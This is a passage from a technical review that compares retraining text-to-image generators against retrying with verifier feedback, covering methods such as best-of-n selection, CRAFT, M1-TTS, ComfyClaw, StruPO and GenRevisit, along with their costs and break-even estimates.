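A suitable test could train a generator on 6,400 new prompts in 200 batches of 32, starting with counting prompts, then colours, then positions, then long prompts that combine them. At regular intervals, researchers would test saved versions on held-out prompts of each kind and on abilities the training prompts never cover, such as legible text and unusual artistic styles. A judge that played no part in training would score the images. Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 per cent would take about 1,400 images per ability from each saved version.

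Variety must be measured separately. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses the average distance between pairs of images, according to two learned measures of visual difference, LPIPS and DreamSim. In a verifier-driven loop, the comparison should include only correct images for the same prompt. Otherwise, a generator that stops drawing the wrong number of keys would appear to have lost variety when it had only stopped making mistakes. The prompts should be ones that the original generator satisfies at least half the time, so that it supplies enough correct images to compare.

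Several versions of the loop would help identify the cause of any loss:

- the ordinary loop, with a buffer that keeps every pair;
- a buffer that keeps only recent pairs;
- the ordinary loop with images from the original generator mixed in;
- the control suggested earlier, in which the original generator draws every image while a copy trains on them.

If the generator forgot less with the recent-only buffer, old pairs would be the likely cause of the forgetting. If the control lost as much variety as the ordinary loop, the cause would be the verifier's selection or the update rule, since the control never trains on its own changed output. Recording the KL divergence throughout would also show whether it predicts forgetting in image generators. Each version would need several runs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

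People would still have to check the judge. At GenEval's price of three dollars an image, labelling 1,400 images each from the original generator and one final version of each loop would cost $21,000 for a single ability. An independent verifier could score the intermediate versions.

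## Is retraining worth more than retrying with the verifier's help?

A verifier can also improve images without changing the generator's weights. It can pick the best of several images, guide edits to a faulty one, or show what to change in the prompt before another attempt. SuperIntelliAgent's test did not include retrying without training, so evidence on retrying alone has to come from other systems.

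### Choosing the best of several images

The simplest method draws several images from different starting noise and keeps the one with the highest score. Karthik, Roth and colleagues did this with ten images per prompt in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2023). They selected images with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and tested the result with TIFA's questions, so selection and grading used different measures. Stable Diffusion 1.4's score rose from 71.6 to 80.4 per cent. Selecting by CLIP similarity raised it only to 72.9 per cent, so much of the benefit depends on the scoring model used for selection.

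Selecting from just two candidates brought Stable Diffusion 1.4 up to the level of version 2.1 on the ImageReward score, and each further candidate added less. Selection can only find a correct image if the generator produces one. With ten attempts and a perfect judge, selection succeeds 89 per cent of the time if one image in five is correct, but only 10 per cent of the time if one in a hundred is. Even with selection, Karthik and colleagues found failures in counting, exact positions and very long prompts.

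### Using the faults to guide the next attempt

*CRAFT* (Kovalev, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2025) uses the failed conditions to revise the prompt. A language model rewrites the user's prompt and turns the original into yes-or-no questions. After each image, the verifier answers the questions and gives a short reason for every "no". The language model then revises the prompt to address those faults. The system keeps the best image so far and stops when every answer is "yes" or it reaches a set limit.

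The main tests allowed two attempts. The scores below are shares of questions answered "yes" on about 1,000 prompts, and the costs are for images 2,048 pixels square:

| Generator | Score, one attempt | Score, CRAFT | Cost, one attempt | Cost, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 0.786 | 0.857 | $0.013 | $0.029 |
| FLUX-Dev | 0.765 | 0.841 | $0.105 | $0.212 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.864 | 0.900 | $0.021 | $0.044 |
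| FLUX-2 Pro | 0.870 | 0.910 | $0.075 | $0.152 |

A fifth generator, Qwen-Image, improved from 0.858 to 0.932 after two further rounds of editing by another model. Almost all the extra cost comes from generating a second image, since two rounds of checking and rewriting cost only $0.0024.

These gains are probably overstated, because GPT-5-nano both guided the revisions and scored the final images. Kovalev and colleagues also tried GenEval but left out the results because its detectors failed on clear pictures. Twenty people who work with AI-generated content did favour CRAFT's images. No test drew two images from the original prompt and kept the better one, so the results don't show how much revision adds beyond selection.

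M1-TTS, which uses the OmniVerifier-M1 verifier, repairs the image instead of starting again. The verifier draws a box around the fault and writes a command to add, delete or modify something there. An editing model carries out the command, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the same loop using an untrained verifier. T2I-CoreBench, one of their two benchmarks, tests composition and reasoning separately:

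| Generator and verifier | WISE | T2I-CoreBench, composition | T2I-CoreBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image alone | 0.62 | 0.780 | 0.493 |
| With untrained verifier | 0.65 | 0.793 | 0.547 |
| With OmniVerifier-M1 | 0.68 | 0.817 | 0.626 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 alone | 0.83 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| With untrained verifier | 0.86 | 0.857 | 0.752 |
| With OmniVerifier-M1 | 0.88 | 0.863 | 0.769 |

Reasoning improved much more than composition. The verifier seems to help most when it has information the generator lacks, such as what the result of a process should look like. With GPT-Image-1.5, composition improved by less than one point, a small gain for a loop that may need several edits.

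### Storing lessons as text

CRAFT and M1-TTS start afresh with every prompt. ComfyClaw keeps what it learns, but as written instructions instead of in weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (*COMFYCLAW*, 2026) built it on ComfyUI, a program in which users create image-generation workflows from connected steps. An agent builds the workflow, a verifier lists the faults in the image, and the agent changes the workflow and tries again. Only 39 per cent of the agent's changes were to the prompt text. Others changed sampling settings, gave different regions their own prompts or attached ready-made LoRA adapters.

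After a batch of prompts, the system groups similar successes and failures and looks for lessons. It can create a skill (a short file of instructions) or revise, merge or delete existing ones. It tests each change on three new prompts and undoes the change if the verifier's average score falls. One skill explains how to keep the right number of objects when the prompt also specifies their positions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the system wrote 318 skills, which accounted for about half of the agent's skill lookups.

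With that agent and the generator Z-Image-Turbo, the GenEval 2 score rose from 41.9 to 62.0, and the average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9 to 77.8. Across all set-ups, Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 10 points over a single attempt and 4 points over the same loop without new skills. Retrying therefore accounts for more of the gain than the new skills do. Some skills also closely fit the benchmarks, including one for drawing exactly seven objects, so the 4 points may not carry over fully to other prompts. The test for new skills is also weak, because the system accepts any change that doesn't lower the average, so a skill with no effect would pass at least half the time.

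### Training the prompt editor or the planner

Developers can also train the model that gives the generator its instructions. Two papers from October 2026 do this with the generator frozen.

Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, train a prompt editor called StruPO. It receives a prompt and a graph of its objects and relations, then deletes, reorders and inserts words. The editor first learns from 144,000 pairs of plain and improved prompts. During reinforcement learning, it then tries four edits of each prompt, and the generator draws three images for each. Averaging the three images' scores keeps one lucky image from making a poor edit look good.

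The editor learned from Stable Diffusion 1.5's images but also worked with other generators. With FLUX.1-dev, the judge found 62.4 per cent of the requested relations, compared with 46.0 per cent when a fixed list of style words was added to the prompt. A LoRA adapter trained for one generator would not normally fit another. But StruPO's graphs represent counts poorly, and on prompts of 40 or more tokens, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the combined score for objects and relations. StruPO can also garble text, as when it turned "wooded area" into "wooarea".

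GenRevisit trains a planner, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that decides whether to draw a new image, edit an earlier one, ask for advice or stop. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, first had it imitate GPT-5.5's decisions on GenEval 2's kind of prompt, then used reinforcement learning. The GenEval 2 scores with Qwen-Image-2512 were:

| Set-up | Score |
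|---|---|
| Generator alone | 29.0 |
| Untrained planner | 49.7 |
| Planner after imitation | 81.5 |
| Planner after imitation and standard GRPO | 80.3 |
| Planner after imitation and modified GRPO | 84.3 |

Standard GRPO gives every decision in a successful run the same credit, including edits that made the image worse. The modified version credits only the drawing and editing steps that made progress. The planner could use up to five images but needed 2.62 on average. The planner also worked with Z-Image-Turbo without further training, scoring 74.4, while that generator alone scored 31.0.

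Part of the planner's advantage comes from going back to an earlier image when an edit goes wrong. In 200 unfinished cases with two attempts left, GPT-5.5 averaged 55.2 when it could edit any earlier image, 52.4 when it had to edit the best one and 50.2 when it had to edit the latest.

The verifier in the loop gives practically the same scores as GenEval 2's official evaluator, and the system always submits the image that this verifier scores highest. The score of 84.3 is therefore not an independent measure, because the planner can raise it by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes as well as by correcting real faults. The large gain from imitation still shows that a fairly small model can learn to use feedback well.

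### Cost, speed and lasting mistakes

The options differ in how much work they repeat for each request and in what remains afterwards:

| Method | Images per request | What remains | How to remove a bad lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 10 in the 2023 test | Nothing | No need |
| CRAFT | 2 in the main tests | Nothing | No need |
| M1-TTS | 1, then up to 10 rounds of editing | Nothing | No need |
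| ComfyClaw | Varies with the number of retries | Written skills | Delete or restore a file |
| StruPO | 2 | The editor's weights | Restore an earlier editor |
| GenRevisit | 2.62 on average | The planner's weights | Restore an earlier planner |
| Retrained generator | 1 | The generator's weights or adapter | Restore an earlier generator |

Selection can be fast with enough processors, because the images can be generated in parallel. Ten images at five seconds each take 50 seconds on one processor but about five seconds on ten. Revision and editing have to wait for each verdict. An average CRAFT round takes about 30 seconds, whereas StruPO takes about 2.2 seconds per prompt on its much smaller generator. A retrained generator adds no delay unless users still want its images checked.

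Restoring an earlier version of the generator also discards everything useful it has learned since. Deleting one of ComfyClaw's skills leaves the others in place, and people can read a skill to see whether it makes sense.

Every method can deliver a wrong image that the verifier accepts, but the methods differ in whether the mistake affects later requests. If the verifier wrongly accepts one image in 1,000, a system that chooses among ten images will encounter such an image about 1 per cent of the time, however long it runs. Retraining the generator can make such images more common. Training an editor or planner on the same verifier carries a similar risk, but the frozen generator limits what they can produce. ComfyClaw can also store a false lesson, but the lesson affects only the prompts for which the agent consults it.

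### When does a training burst pay for itself?

Retraining has an initial cost, while retrying costs something on every request. Suppose an attempt costs $c$, and the system retries until an image passes. If a share $q$ of attempts pass, an accepted image costs $c/q$ on average. A training burst that costs $T$ and raises the pass rate from $q_0$ to $q_1$ pays for itself after $N$ accepted images:

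$$N=\frac{T}{c\,(1/q_0-1/q_1)}$$

The example below rests on these assumptions:

- an attempt costs $0.014, based on CRAFT's prices for one FLUX-Schnell image and one check;
- a burst takes 15 minutes on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, so it costs $0.50;
- the training images come from ordinary use and cost nothing extra;
- half of all attempts pass before training;
- the improvement is real, lasts and does not harm other abilities.

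| What the cost of the burst includes | Total cost | Images to break even, 50 to 51% | Images to break even, 50 to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $0.50 | 910 | 110 |
| Training and an automatic test on 2,212 images | $31 | 57,000 | 6,700 |
| The same, with people checking 200 images | $631 | 1.15 million | 135,000 |

The automatic test is the size of GenEval with four images per prompt, and the human checks use GenEval's original price of three dollars an image. A gain of one point per burst is close to the 11 points over ten bursts that SuperIntelliAgent reported for Janus-1.3B. Training is cheap in this example, and most of the cost comes from checking that the new weights have not made something else worse. A system that only retries does not need to do this check after every batch.

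Training after every 32 prompts, as SuperIntelliAgent did on GenEval, would add 1.6 cents per prompt even without any tests. It could save at most 1.4 cents, and only if every first attempt passed. On these assumptions, training that often would never pay for itself in money alone. To do so, it would have to become less frequent or stop once the gains shrank. The time saved could still justify training that often, since raising the pass rate from 50 to 60 per cent avoids one attempt for every three accepted images.

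But on difficult prompts, training that raises the pass rate from 1 to 2 per cent would save 50 attempts and $0.70 per accepted image. Even with the automatic test, the burst would pay for itself after about 45 images. A short burst may not achieve this, however, because SuperIntelliAgent's loop gets few training pairs from such prompts. The training on coloured shapes described earlier made large gains on hard tasks, but it used 2.3 million generated images.

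### The closest studies to a fair comparison

A fair test would give retraining and retrying the same verifier and the same total computation, including the cost of later requests. It would use prompts that neither method had seen and a judge that neither had used. Ye and colleagues come close in comparing their prompt editor with DPOK, a 2023 method that trains the generator by reinforcement learning. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same reward and 100 processor-hours of reinforcement learning. The table also includes a loop in which GPT-4o criticised the image and rewrote the prompt three times:

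| Method | Objects and relations found | TIFA | Training, processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of style words | 74.6% | Not reported | 0 |
| Retrained generator (DPOK) | 77.6% | 0.762 | 100 |
| GPT-4o loop with four images | 78.8% | Not reported | 0 |
| Trained prompt editor | 80.7% | 0.789 | 180 |

All results come from the same 2,000 unseen prompts. The first score uses the same kind of judge as the training reward, while TIFA played no part in training. The editor beat the retrained generator on both, but it had 80 extra hours of supervised training and all those example prompts. A newer method such as Flow-GRPO might also have trained the generator better than DPOK did. The GPT-4o loop beat the retrained generator by a small margin, but it used a much stronger critic and drew four images per prompt instead of one.

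The D-OPCD experiment described earlier compares retrying and retraining more directly, because it tested the same generator with and without each. Retrying helped more than training, though the test was too small to be certain of that order. The trained generator still scored 4.8 points higher when the agent could retry, so training did not replace retrying.
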